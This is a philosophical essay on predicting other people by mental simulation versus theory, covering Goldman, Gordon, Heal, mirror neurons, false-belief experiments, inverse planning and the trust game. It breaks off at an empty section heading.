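# Predicting other people by mental simulation, and why it fails for unlike minds

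## What it means to predict another person by simulating them

A chess player can try to predict her opponent's next move by imagining herself in the opponent's position. She takes on the aims she supposes her opponent to have and looks for the move she would then make. If she would take the bishop, she expects her opponent to take it, and she plans for that. People also predict one another this way outside chess. A negotiator, for example, might guess what offer the other side will accept by asking what she would accept in their position.

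The chess player is engaged in mindreading, which in philosophy and psychology means working out what another person believes, wants, feels or intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example of its uses. Suppose you know that Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store. You can then explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and arrange to meet him there. Mindreading does not require kindness, since the chess player puts herself in her opponent's place in order to beat her.

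A prediction made by simulating someone need not name a single action. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, people usually expect any of a range of actions from one another and would be surprised by others. A chess player may not know which of two captures her opponent will make and still be sure that he will not give away his queen.

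A little evidence links chess to this kind of imagining. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Secret of the Masters*, compared fifteen experienced chess players aged eleven and twelve with fifteen children who had no chess training. Each child judged what an avatar on a screen could see, or what they could see themselves, and the chess players did better. But the groups were small, and children who are already good at taking another's viewpoint may be more likely to stick with chess. The task also involved judging what another person sees, which is much simpler than predicting what they will choose.

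### Two accounts of how people do it

If a woman wants a copy of *The New York Times* and believes that a kiosk called News & Booze sells it, almost anyone would predict that she will go to the kiosk. Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people make this prediction.

Theory-theory is the view that people understand others by applying a body of mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge consists of "folk" laws that connect what people perceive, want and believe with what they do. The kiosk case falls under what philosophers call the law of the practical syllogism: if a person wants a certain outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide on that action. She wants the newspaper and believes that going to News & Booze will get her one, so the predictor concludes that she will decide to go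 there. ("Other things being equal" allows for exceptions, such as her having no money or a broken leg.) The predictor need not be able to state the law. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares this knowledge with grammar, which lets a speaker hear at once that a sentence is wrong even if she could never write down the rule it breaks. Theory-theorists disagree about where the laws come from. Some think children arrive at them as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses, while others think a large part of the theory is innate.

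Simulation theory is the view that people understand others mainly by running their own mental processes on imagined inputs. On this account, the predictor pretends to want the newspaper and to believe that News & Booze sells it, then considers what to do. In her imagination, she decides to go to the kiosk. She doesn't act on this decision, but she now expects the other woman to make it. She reaches this prediction through the same process she uses to make her own everyday decisions, without consulting a law about wants and beliefs.

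In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992), two critics of simulation theory, compare predicting a person to predicting how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. An engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. Theory-theorists think people predict each other by the first method, using a theory of psychology they don't know they have. Simulation theorists think people use the second method, with their own minds as the model.

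In the kiosk example, both methods easily give the same answer, so it is hard to see why the choice between them matters. Robert Gordon, one of the founders of simulation theory, offers a case that is harder to explain with a law. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, he asks what a sprinter will do on meeting a puddle in the hundred metres. People generally avoid puddles, and sprinters generally avoid losing time. Gordon reports that he has no rule for which tendency wins. He lets his own competing wishes settle the matter, and the answer changes with the situation, such as whether it is a practice run or the real race. This suggests that he is simulating the sprinter, but it doesn't settle the issue, because theory-theorists hold that most of the rules operate outside awareness and so would expect him not to find one by introspection.

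Some predictions do rely on a rule. If I know that Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can conclude that he is happy without imagining anything. Few people in the field now think that either account covers every case, and each label stands for a family of views, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*. The kiosk example shows one practical difference between the methods. The textbook method fails when the predictor's laws are false, whereas the wind-tunnel method fails when the predictor would choose differently from the person she is predicting.

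### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than its name. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume used the word "sympathy" for the way feelings pass from one person to another, and he thought it worked so well because people resemble one another closely. Adam Smith made imagination central in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that because we cannot feel another person's pain directly, we form an idea of it by imagining what we would feel in their situation. Gordon counts both as forerunners.

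German writers took up related ideas around the turn of the twentieth century. Wilhelm Dilthey held that historians have to understand people from the inside, and Theodor Lipps wrote about *Einfühlung*, later translated into English as "empathy". By the middle of the century, Davies recounts, the idea came up mostly in debates about method, in which philosophers such as R. G. Collingwood argued over whether people can be explained in the same way as physical objects. In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that reporting what someone believes is a kind of dramatic performance, in which we project ourselves into the state of mind we imagine the speaker was in and then say what comes naturally in that state.

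Meanwhile, cognitive science had taken the opposite approach. From the 1960s on, researchers explained many mental skills, such as speaking a language, recognising objects and solving mathematical problems, by positing a store of internal rules or principles. As Stich and Nichols observe, it seemed natural to suppose that understanding other people worked the same way. The assumption became so ingrained that "theory of mind" became a common name for the skill itself, even though the name presupposes that the skill depends on a theory.

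The philosophers Gordon and Jane Heal independently challenged it in 1986. Gordon's paper "Folk Psychology as Simulation" started from the predictions people make about themselves. In a passage that Davies quotes, Gordon imagines hearing footsteps in the basement, asks "what shall I do now?", and answers by forming a pretend intention in response to the pretend fact. He then extended the method to other people, provided that one adjusts for the relevant differences between them and oneself. Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* (1986, reprinted 2003) contrasted a "functional" strategy with a "replicative" one. On the functional strategy, we treat other people like stars or clouds, as complicated objects whose insides we cannot see and must guess at from their outward behaviour. Heal thought it much more plausible that we use the replicative strategy, in which we recreate the other person's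 thinking for ourselves.

In his 1989 paper "Interpretation Psychologized", Alvin Goldman argued that a person can simulate someone else's mind accurately even if she has no theory of how minds work, as long as the process running in her is the same as the one running in the other person, or similar in the relevant ways.

Part of the appeal of simulation was that it saves effort. Nearly forty years after his first paper, Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, still treats as central the question of why a system would go to the trouble of building a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in for them. The saved effort is only worthwhile if the stand-in is similar enough to the system it is used to predict.

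### Why trust depends on prediction

Trusting someone, in the plainest sense, means relying on what we expect them to do. A woman who lends her car to a neighbour expects to get it back, and acts on that expectation before she can know whether it is correct. Trust always requires such an expectation, but many philosophers think it also requires something more, since we feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise and only annoyed when a clock stops.

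There are many ways to predict what someone will do. A bank can lend based on a credit record, without its staff imagining themselves as the borrower. Contracts and courts also help by penalizing some kinds of conduct. But with a stranger, or with a friend in a situation new to both of you, there may be no record to consult, and asking "what would I do in his place?" is then one of the few methods left.

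Researchers who study trust have found it useful to reduce it to games with a handful of rules. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, at the same time and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The points they earn depend on both choices, and a common version uses the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
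| **You defect** | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So you do better by defecting whatever the other player does, and the same is true for them. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

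A player who cares only about her own points, and who will never meet the other player again, doesn't need to predict what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, she earns 3*p* points on average by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* by defecting. Defecting therefore earns her 1 + *p* more points on average, whatever the value of *p*.

Most people are not quite like this player, and for them the forecast can decide what they do. Suppose she would feel so bad about cheating someone who had cooperated with her that the 5 points would be worth only 2 to her. Defecting is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Cooperating is still worth 3*p*, which is more whenever *p* is above one half. So with the same values, she will cooperate if she thinks the other player probably will, and defect if she thinks the other player probably won't.

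In the trust game, by contrast, even a wholly selfish player needs to predict what the other will do. One player, the sender, starts with some money, say 10 dollars, and may pass any part of it to a second player, the receiver. The experimenter triples whatever she passes, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to give back. If the sender passes all 10 dollars, the receiver gets 30. If he returns half, they both finish with 15. If he keeps everything, she finishes with nothing and has no way to make him pay. The sender gains by passing money only if the receiver returns more than a third of what he gets. A sender who expects him to care only about money will therefore keep her 10 dollars, and the two players will miss out on the 20 dollars that tripling would have added.

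She has probably never met him, so to guess what he will do, she can do what the chess player does and imagine herself in his place. She imagines having 30 dollars because a stranger took a chance on her, and asks herself how much she would send back. If the answer is 15, the gamble looks like a good one. But she has learned only what she would do, and she is betting her money that he would do the same.

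### Other minds

Her wager looks reasonable when the receiver is much like her. It is less obviously reasonable if he grew up among people with different customs about money and favours, or if he has thought several steps further about the game than she has. People now also try to predict things that are not people, such as language models. A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text, most of it written by people, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. Because it replies in ordinary prose, a user can easily slip into predicting its next answer by asking herself what she would say.

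Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagined a physical version of mental simulation. Suppose I could unhook my heart, feed it pretend inputs and watch what it did. To predict how fast your heart would beat after you climbed three flights of stairs, I would give mine the equivalent inputs and measure its rate. Heal notes that this assumes my heart and yours are relevantly similar. If I used my heart to make predictions about an octopus, which has three hearts, I would still get a number, but I couldn't tell from the procedure that it was wrong. Using one's own mind to predict another carries the same risk when the two minds differ in relevant ways.

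## How the simulation runs, step by step

Frank is standing outside the Central Café. He wants a beer and believes the café sells it. His friend Lisa knows this and expects him to go in. Alvin Goldman's *Simulating Minds* (2006) gives the best-developed account of how simulation could produce her expectation. The account has three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels simulation, introspection and judgement.

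In the first stage, Lisa pretends, as in the kiosk example. She feeds an imagined desire for beer and an imagined belief about the café into the mental mechanism she uses for her own decisions, and it produces an imagined decision to go in. Philosophers say she runs this mechanism "off-line" because its output doesn't guide her actions. They call her imagined desire, belief and decision "pretend" states, meaning imperfect copies of the real ones.

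In the second stage, Lisa notices her imagined decision and recognises it as a decision rather than a wish or a fear. Goldman calls this step introspection and sees it as closer to perceiving than to reasoning. The process takes the neural properties of the state as input and gives the type of state as output.

In the third stage, Lisa attributes the decision to Frank by judging that he will decide to go in. Goldman counts only this judgement as mindreading and treats the first two stages as its causes. After all, Lisa could imagine deciding to have a beer without thinking about Frank.

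The same procedure works for beliefs, including ones that Lisa doesn't share. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching TV. Lisa may find the second belief silly, but she can imagine holding both, and her own reasoning will then lead her to the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching TV. She recognises this as a belief and attributes it to Tom. In doing so, she relies on Tom drawing the same conclusions from the same premises as she would. If he has never put his two beliefs together, she will be wrong about him.

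Critics have objected most to the second stage. If people have to introspect before they can read other minds, then introspection should appear first, both in childhood and in evolution. Some people should also lose the ability to read other minds but still introspect well. Peter Carruthers, a theory-theorist, argued in 2009 that researchers have found neither creatures that introspect without reading other minds nor patients who have lost only that ability.

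### Running the mind on imagined inputs

The first stage works only if Lisa can run her decision-making on inputs she merely imagines. The best evidence that people can do something like this comes from visual imagination. When people picture an object, some of the brain areas they use for seeing become active, and their eyes move roughly as they would if the object were there. Patients with left neglect, who fail to perceive the left half of the space in front of them, also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. Some other patients systematically mistake mental images for things they are seeing.

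The evidence is weaker for beliefs and decisions, including the choices Lisa wants to predict, than for sights. Imagined beliefs do behave like real ones in some ways. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, can conclude within her imagination that people in Rome speak French. A single mechanism for real and imagined beliefs would explain why they combine so easily, and reusing an existing mechanism would have been easier to evolve than building a second one. But these arguments only make a shared mechanism plausible. Direct evidence for one is scarce, and philosophers still disagree about whether imagined desires and decisions are close enough to real ones to count as copies.

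### What counts as a simulation

Philosophers have defined mental simulation in two main ways, by resemblance and by reuse, and each definition has an awkward counterexample.

Under the resemblance definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in some significant respect, such as its content, how it feels or the brain activity behind it. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana while Frank pictures one. His mental image resembles her experience, so it correctly counts as a simulation of it. But her experience also resembles his image, so the definition implies that Lisa is simulating Frank just by looking at a banana. Goldman therefore added the requirement that the simulating state fulfil one of its functions by resembling the other. One function of a mental image is to resemble what someone would see, but seeing does not have the function of resembling mental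 images.

Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that this still doesn't separate simulation from theory. A woman might know so much about vision that she could work out by reasoning how a banana looks and form a matching image. Her image would resemble Lisa's experience and fulfil its function, but she would have reached it by applying a theory. Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse. The primary function of people's visual mechanism is seeing, and they reuse it when they picture something. Frank's image is a simulation because he formed it this way, while the woman's isn't because she relied on reasoning.

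Goldman replied with a case in which Lisa is looking at the banana and Frank is picturing the Golden Gate Bridge. Frank is reusing his visual mechanism, but it would be bizarre to say that he is simulating Lisa's experience, since the bridge looks nothing like a banana. Several philosophers have since combined the two definitions, and Goldman seems to have come to accept a mixed account. On the combined definition, a simulation must both resemble the other mental state and come from reusing the type of mechanism that produced that state.

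Lisa's imagined decision about the café meets both conditions. She can reuse her own decision-making whenever she likes, but the resemblance depends on Frank deciding the way she does.

Heal thought the combined definition asked for too much. Suppose the human mind had two decision-making mechanisms that followed exactly the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. Lisa's imagined decision would then come from a different mechanism than Frank's real one, so the definition wouldn't count it as a simulation, although it would predict what he does just as well. Heal concluded that a definition should leave mechanisms out. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft answered that assuming one mechanism is simpler than assuming two. They also argued that people's real beliefs and desires affect the decisions they make in imagination, which would be hard to explain if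 separate mechanisms handled the two. They may well be right about human brains, but Heal's example suggests that, for prediction, the predictor's process has to follow the same principles as the other person's, and that sharing a physical basis matters much less.

The combined definition also covers cases in which nobody is trying to understand anyone. If Napoleon pictured a red apple in 1815, he reused his visual mechanism to form an image that resembles what a woman saw yesterday when she looked at a red apple. Under the definition, he simulated her experience, although she was born long after he died. Defenders accept this result because they use "simulation" as a technical term. Their claim that people use simulation to read one another's minds is separate and needs its own evidence.

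### Simulating without trying

Lisa chose to imagine Frank's situation. Goldman calls this high-level simulation, which is typically conscious and voluntary and can start without anything present to trigger it. He thinks imagination directs it and uses other systems as needed, such as the visual system to picture a scene. As evidence, he points to a single brain network that is active when people remember their past, imagine their future, find their way around, or take another person's viewpoint.

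Low-level simulation is typically unconscious and automatic, and is triggered by something the person perceives. The main evidence for it comes from an accidental discovery by Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma, Italy. The team was recording from single neurons in area F5 of the macaque monkey's brain, which helps to control actions such as grasping. Between trials, some of these neurons fired when a monkey sat still and watched an experimenter pick up an object. They also fired when the monkey performed the same type of action itself. Researchers named them mirror neurons. Later studies suggested that humans have similar mechanisms for actions, touch, pain and disgust.

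Bruno Wicker and colleagues (2003) scanned volunteers' brains while they watched videos of people making disgusted faces, and then while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula, a region deep in the brain's outer layer, responded preferentially in both cases. Simulation theorists see this as reuse. They presume that the disgust system first evolved to keep people away from spoiled food, germs and parasites, and later also came to respond to other people's disgust, which would have helped them learn what not to eat. Mirrored disgust resembles first-hand disgust in its neural basis and, when it is conscious, in how it feels.

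On Goldman's model, Lisa sees John's disgusted face, undergoes mirrored disgust, recognises it as disgust, and judges that John is disgusted. The scans support only the first part of this sequence, in which seeing the face produces mirrored disgust. A brain scanner also measures blood flow across many thousands of neurons, so it can't show whether the same cells respond when a person feels disgust and when they see it in someone else.

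### The dispute over mirror neurons

In 1998, Goldman and Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons, proposed that these cells might be part of the mechanism for simulation. Rizzolatti and his colleagues went further, claiming that we understand an action because seeing it activates the motor representation we would use to perform it. If they were right, people would constantly understand actions by simulating them, without noticing.

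The critics' main complaint is that this evidence is only correlational. Mirror neurons fire when a monkey watches an action, but this doesn't show that they help it understand the action. Pierre Jacob and Gergely Csibra have each suggested that the understanding comes first. On Jacob's version, an observer works out by other means what someone intends, and the mirror mechanism then computes the person's next movement from that intention. If you saw a man reach for a cup, you would first understand that he wants to drink, and your mirror mechanism would then anticipate him lifting it to his mouth. Mirror neurons would be active whenever people understand an action, as Rizzolatti's account also predicts, but would contribute nothing to the understanding.

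Hickok (2009), in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys*, argued that no data from monkeys test the theory directly and that the human evidence makes a strong case against it. Kilner (2011), in *More than one pathway to action understanding*, found little evidence that mirror neurons let people infer the intention behind an action. Some researchers had taken mirror neuron activity itself as a sign of understanding. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* (2014) argues that this is circular, because a valid experiment has to measure understanding separately.

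Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, a review that draws on brain stimulation, studies of patients and detailed analysis of scans, concludes that the brain areas containing mirror neurons help people with low-level processing, such as telling one type of grip from another, but don't help them infer what someone intends. According to *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?* (2025), a survey of research from 1996 to 2024, criticisms such as Hickok's led to a more cautious reappraisal.

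The stronger view still has supporters. *Effects of intention understanding and brief imitative experience on the mirror neuron* (2025) describes action understanding as the main function of the mirror neuron system. It cites an experiment in which this system responded more strongly to a hand picking up empty plates for washing than to a hand picking up a teacup from a messy table. That result is also a correlation, and Jacob could explain it by supposing that the viewers had already worked out what the hand was going to do. *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* (2026) states that researchers still lack causal neurophysiological evidence about what the different types of cell contribute. One reason it gives is that the original theory did not independently define "understanding", so experimenters tested recognition, discrimination or prediction instead.

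Goldman replies that the best evidence comes from emotions, and that the argument over actions is a distraction. He and Chandra Sripada (2005) collected cases in which people who could no longer feel an emotion also had trouble recognising it in faces. Luca Barlassina (2013) developed the argument using Huntington's disease, which damages the disgust mirror mechanism and other parts of the brain. Patients have difficulty both feeling disgust and seeing it in someone's face, although they can still perceive faces and know what disgust is.

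Such losses are better evidence than Wicker's scans because they suggest that people need to be able to feel disgust to recognise it in a face. They are not conclusive, since a disease that damages several parts of the brain might impair the two abilities separately. The patients could still recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces, and Barlassina concluded that people use some theory as well as simulation.

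*The body in language, the language beyond the body* (2026) describes an experiment in which healthy people whose mirror systems were more active, both when they performed actions and when they heard the sounds of those actions, scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. Differences in this activity explained about 40 percent of the variation in scores. However, a high score doesn't show that someone reads other people correctly.

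Even if the critics are right about mirror neurons, Lisa may still have simulated Frank's decision. She relied on imagination and her own decision-making, and Goldman's account of that process doesn't require mirror neurons.

### Imagining being the other person

Gordon agrees with Goldman that Lisa simulates Frank, but he thinks she can do it without introspection. In his view, Goldman overlooks the difference between imagining oneself in someone's situation and imagining being that person in it. Gordon compares the second to an actor becoming a character. Lisa would shift the centre of her imagined world to Frank, so that "I" refers to him within the simulation. Gordon thinks she is then already representing Frank's state of mind, and doesn't need to form the judgement "Frank has decided to go in".

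Several philosophers, including Goldman and Heal, reject this because undergoing an imagined state is a different mental event from judging that someone else is in it. If Lisa catches John's disgust but never forms a thought about John, it seems odd to say that she has read his mind. Gordon answers that most mindreading happens without such judgements, which would mean that people often interact without applying concepts such as "belief" or "disgust".

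Sometimes Lisa does want to say what Frank believes. Gordon explains how she does this using an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. To find out whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you ask whether Manchester *is* bigger than Sheffield, rather than searching your mind for the belief. If your answer is yes, you believe it. Gordon calls this an ascent routine. Lisa can follow it while imagining being Frank. She asks whether the café sells beer, answers from his point of view that it does, and reports that Frank believes the café sells beer.

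Carruthers objects that this method may work for beliefs but is hard to extend to goals, decisions and intentions, let alone to wondering or fearing. Gordon's 1986 question, "what shall I do now?", seems to work in a similar way for intentions, because Lisa can answer it by considering the situation. It is harder to think of a question about the world that she could answer to find out that she is wondering about something.

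The two kinds of imagining can also lead to different predictions. Suppose the café is crowded and Frank is shy. Lisa may predict that he will go straight in if she imagines herself outside, but that he will hesitate if she imagines being Frank. She can only imagine being shy as Frank, though, if she already knows that he is shy.

Gordon also argued, in 2005, that simulation allows us to regard something as having a mind in the first place. He reasoned that to regard something as having a mind is to regard it as another "I", and therefore as something whose place one could imagine taking. Daniel Dennett had used the example of imagining oneself as a suspension bridge to argue that simulation is theory in disguise. Gordon replied that if one can fancifully put oneself in the bridge's place, one can just as fancifully credit it with a mind. Even if he is right, someone might still be able to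 predict a thing's behaviour without simulating it, by using a theory of its internal states and never thinking of it as an "I".

### What Heal leaves out

Goldman regards simulation theory as a scientific hypothesis to be tested by experiments. But Heal wrote in 1998 that we can know a priori, without experiments, that simulation has a substantial role in how we understand people. On her view, simulation would keep that role even if Hickok's case against mirror neurons were entirely correct.

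She claims less than Goldman, however, about what people can simulate. She restricts simulation to rational links between states with content, meaning states about something, such as beliefs and desires. Lisa's prediction about Frank qualifies, because his desire for a beer and his belief about the café are reasons for going in.

Heal contrasts this with a case in which I know you have taken a certain drug and want to predict your state of mind. The drug acts chemically rather than by giving you reasons to think or feel anything, so I can't reproduce its effect by imagining that I have taken it too. I need to know what the drug usually does to people, which is a piece of theory. I could take the drug myself and see what happens, but that wouldn't count as mental simulation.

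Heal extends this to every case in which a mental state is the cause or effect of a merely causal process. Her restriction would presumably exclude much of what simulation theorists say about mirrored disgust, since a foul smell causes disgust without being a premise from which anyone infers it. She can accept this because she thinks mindreading is mainly working out what people will think and decide, given their reasons. She also thinks simulation fails when a person moves from one thought to another in a way that isn't rationally intelligible. If Frank wanted a beer, believed the café sold it, and concluded that he should go home and count his spoons, Lisa could not have predicted this by imagining his desire and belief.

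## The rival account, and the condition that the two minds be alike

Imagining Frank's desire for a beer won't let Lisa predict that he will count his spoons. But she could easily predict it if she had noticed over the years that he goes home and counts them whenever a crowd makes him nervous. Theory-theorists think people predict one another mostly from knowledge about how minds work, although most of this knowledge is about people in general rather than individuals like Frank. Such knowledge can help a predictor even when she can't see why anyone would behave that way, so it can cover phobias, odd habits and the effects of drugs, which Heal thinks nobody can simulate.

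*Second Thoughts on Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1995) counts any stored body of information about how minds produce behaviour as a theory, whether it consists of laws, rules of thumb or typical cases. Having this information might be more like knowing how to cook, or what is polite, than like knowing physics, and some of it might be false. Goldman had objected that few mothers recite principles of psychology to their children. Stich and Nichols replied that few mothers recite the rules of grammar either, and children still learn to speak.

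This breadth protects theory-theory from a lot of criticism, since showing that people don't use lawlike generalisations refutes only one version of it. But it also makes the view hard to test, because whatever a person predicts, one can usually suppose that some belief about minds led her to it.

### How children might come by a theory

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that children develop a theory of minds the way scientists develop their theories. The evidence comes largely from a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the classic version, a doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the ball to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the ball when she returns. Four-year-olds correctly answer the basket, but three-year-olds get it wrong. On Gopnik and Wellman's account,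 three-year-olds have a theory that doesn't yet allow for false beliefs, and they have revised it by age four.

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, adds that two-year-olds reason accurately about people whose desires or perceptions differ from their own, but take at least another year to do the same for beliefs. Two-year-olds already have beliefs of their own, so a lack of beliefs to simulate with can't explain the delay. Saxe concludes that they lack the concept of belief. A simulation theorist could answer that it is harder to set aside what you believe about the ball than what you like to eat, but would need separate evidence for this.

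Other theory-theorists, including Alan Leslie and Peter Carruthers, think that much of the theory is innate. On their view, its core matures in a specialised part of the mind, so children don't have to discover it. An experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) seems to support them. Fifteen-month-old infants watched an actor hide a toy in a green box. In one version, the toy then slid into a yellow box without the actor noticing. The infants looked longer if she then reached into the yellow box than if she reached into the green one. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so these infants seem to have expected her to act on her false belief.

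If the infants understood the actor's beliefs, they had little time to gain that understanding by testing hypotheses. But Goldman and Lucy Jordan (2013) suggested that the infants imagined the scene from the actor's perspective, with the toy still in the green box, and did not think about her beliefs. On that reading, the experiment is evidence of a simple kind of simulation.

### Planning in reverse

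Theory-theorists have usually stated their laws in words, with "other things being equal" attached. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed a version that yields numbers. They assumed that observers expect other people to pursue their goals roughly efficiently, given their surroundings. If an observer knows someone's goal, this assumption tells her which actions to expect. If she sees the actions, she can work backwards to the goal using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence:

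P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal given what the person did and where. The first term on the right is how likely those actions would be if she had that goal, and the second is how likely the goal was before anyone saw her act. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

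Suppose Lisa sees Frank leave home and thinks he is equally likely to be going to the café or the library. A wall stands in his way, and he can take the road around it or go through a gap in the middle. The road is two minutes quicker if he is going to the café, and the gap is two minutes quicker if he is going to the library. Frank takes the road.

The model allows for people not always choosing the best route. It makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(βv), where *v* is the option's value (here, minus the number of minutes it takes) and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If β is 0.7, the slower route is e^(−1.4), or about a quarter, as likely as the quicker one. Frank would then take the road about 80 percent of the time if he were going to the café, and about 20 percent of the time if he were going to the library. So the probability that he is going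 to the café is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Lisa can use this to predict what he will do next. Suppose the road later forks, and someone would turn left 90 percent of the time if going to the café and 10 percent of the time if going to the library. The chance that Frank turns left is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Her confidence about where he is going depends heavily on how efficient she thinks he is. With β at 2, seeing him take the road would make her 98 percent sure of the café. With β at 0, she would assume he chooses at random and learn nothing from his route.

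Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of a dot moving around walls on a grid. Participants were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. One group rated how likely each of three marked goals was as the dot moved. Another saw a longer stretch of the route and rated which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. A third watched the dot reach its goal one or more times and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions of four models. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

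| What the model assumes | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | Future route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a simple rule that uses only the latest move, and in the first experiment it did almost as well as the best model. Its ratings differed from people's when the dot had gone around a wall with a gap in it and its latest moves fitted two goals equally well. People took the detour into account and rated the goal that explained it nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule rated the two goals about the same.

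The third experiment is closest to the kind of prediction Lisa makes, because people had to say what the dot would do next. When it repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same spot, they expected it to go there from a new starting place too. The model that allowed for a stop on the way matched their predictions, and the others did badly. But no single model did best in all three experiments. Also, most people find a short path through a simple maze in much the same way. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to scenes with more than one agent, to model how people judge whether one is helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill.

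These results show that people reason as if others plan efficiently, but not that they hold a theory containing that principle. As Baker and colleagues point out, an observer could instead use her own ability to plan and ask which goal would have led her to move that way. They suggested measuring how each observer plans her own routes and testing whether this predicts how she interprets other people's.

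### Dennett's bridge

Dennett argued in 1987 that Lisa needs a theory of planning even if she can use her own planning in this way. If she pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what she will do when the wind blows, her answer will depend on what she knows about physics. If she wrongly believes that a bridge can't hold anything heavier than itself, she will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant. Pretending adds nothing to her theory of bridges and repeats its mistakes. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. If it isn't, simulation theory is a form of theory-theory.

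Heal and Goldman replied that simulating a person differs from simulating a bridge. Nothing in Lisa behaves as a bridge does in the wind, so she has to predict its movement from her knowledge of physics. But her decision-making works like Frank's, so she can predict what he will do when he wants a beer by imagining that she wants one and seeing what she would decide.

The psychologist Paul Harris gave an example of simulation. Suppose you have to predict which sentences on a list most English speakers judged ungrammatical. You would probably do very well by reading each sentence and asking whether it sounds wrong to you. It would be strange if you kept a second copy of English grammar in your head for predicting other people. Stich and Nichols, who are critics of simulation, agree that people predict this way, but they add that it only tells you what other speakers believe about a sentence.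 You could still use either a theory or a simulation to predict what they will do based on that belief.

Harris's example also shows that simulation can work between people who have little in common. Your sense of English grammar is a good guide to what another English speaker will find ungrammatical, even if you disagree about politics and money, but it won't help you predict how she will vote. Simulation requires relevant similarity, meaning that the predictor's mental process must work like the target's in the respects that matter for the prediction.

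The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that this condition makes simulation depend on theory after all. If simulation works only because people are alike, he reasoned, then anyone who uses it has to assume that the other person is like her. She must get this assumption from a general principle, such as "human beings are psychologically similar", and this principle is a piece of theory.

Defenders of simulation answer that the two minds must be alike, but the predictor doesn't have to believe that they are. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, and no knowledge of that structure is involved. Similarly, Lisa can predict Frank correctly because he decides as she does, even if she has never thought about whether he does.

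I find no flaw in this as an account of how Lisa arrives at her prediction.

The answer doesn't help the sender in the trust game decide how far to rely on her prediction, though. Unlike salt, which dissolves without making a choice, she has to choose whether to hand over her 10 dollars. To have a reason to trust her forecast, she needs grounds for thinking that the receiver is like her, and that requires Jackson's principle or something like it.

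### When the other person is different

Suppose Lisa hates losing money and Frank loves to gamble. A stranger offers Frank a coin toss that will either double the 50 dollars in his pocket or lose it. Lisa imagines being offered the bet, decides to keep the money, and expects Frank to keep his. She is wrong, and she can only do better if she knows that Frank enjoys risk and roughly how much, which is a piece of theory about him. Once she knows this, she can imagine enjoying risk herself and use her own decision-making to predict his choice.

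This repair works because Frank differs from Lisa in what he wants, which is an input to his decision. It wouldn't work if he differed in how he decides. Suppose he settles every bet by repeating his last choice. Lisa could imagine all of his beliefs and desires correctly and still get the wrong answer, because she would weigh up the bet and he wouldn't. To predict him, she would have to set aside her own decision-making and apply the rule "Frank repeats his last choice", which is a theory of his behavior, like the theory she would use to predict how a bridge behaves. Most people decide somewhat as Lisa does, and the more they differ from her, the more of her prediction has to come from theory.

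### What people's mistakes show

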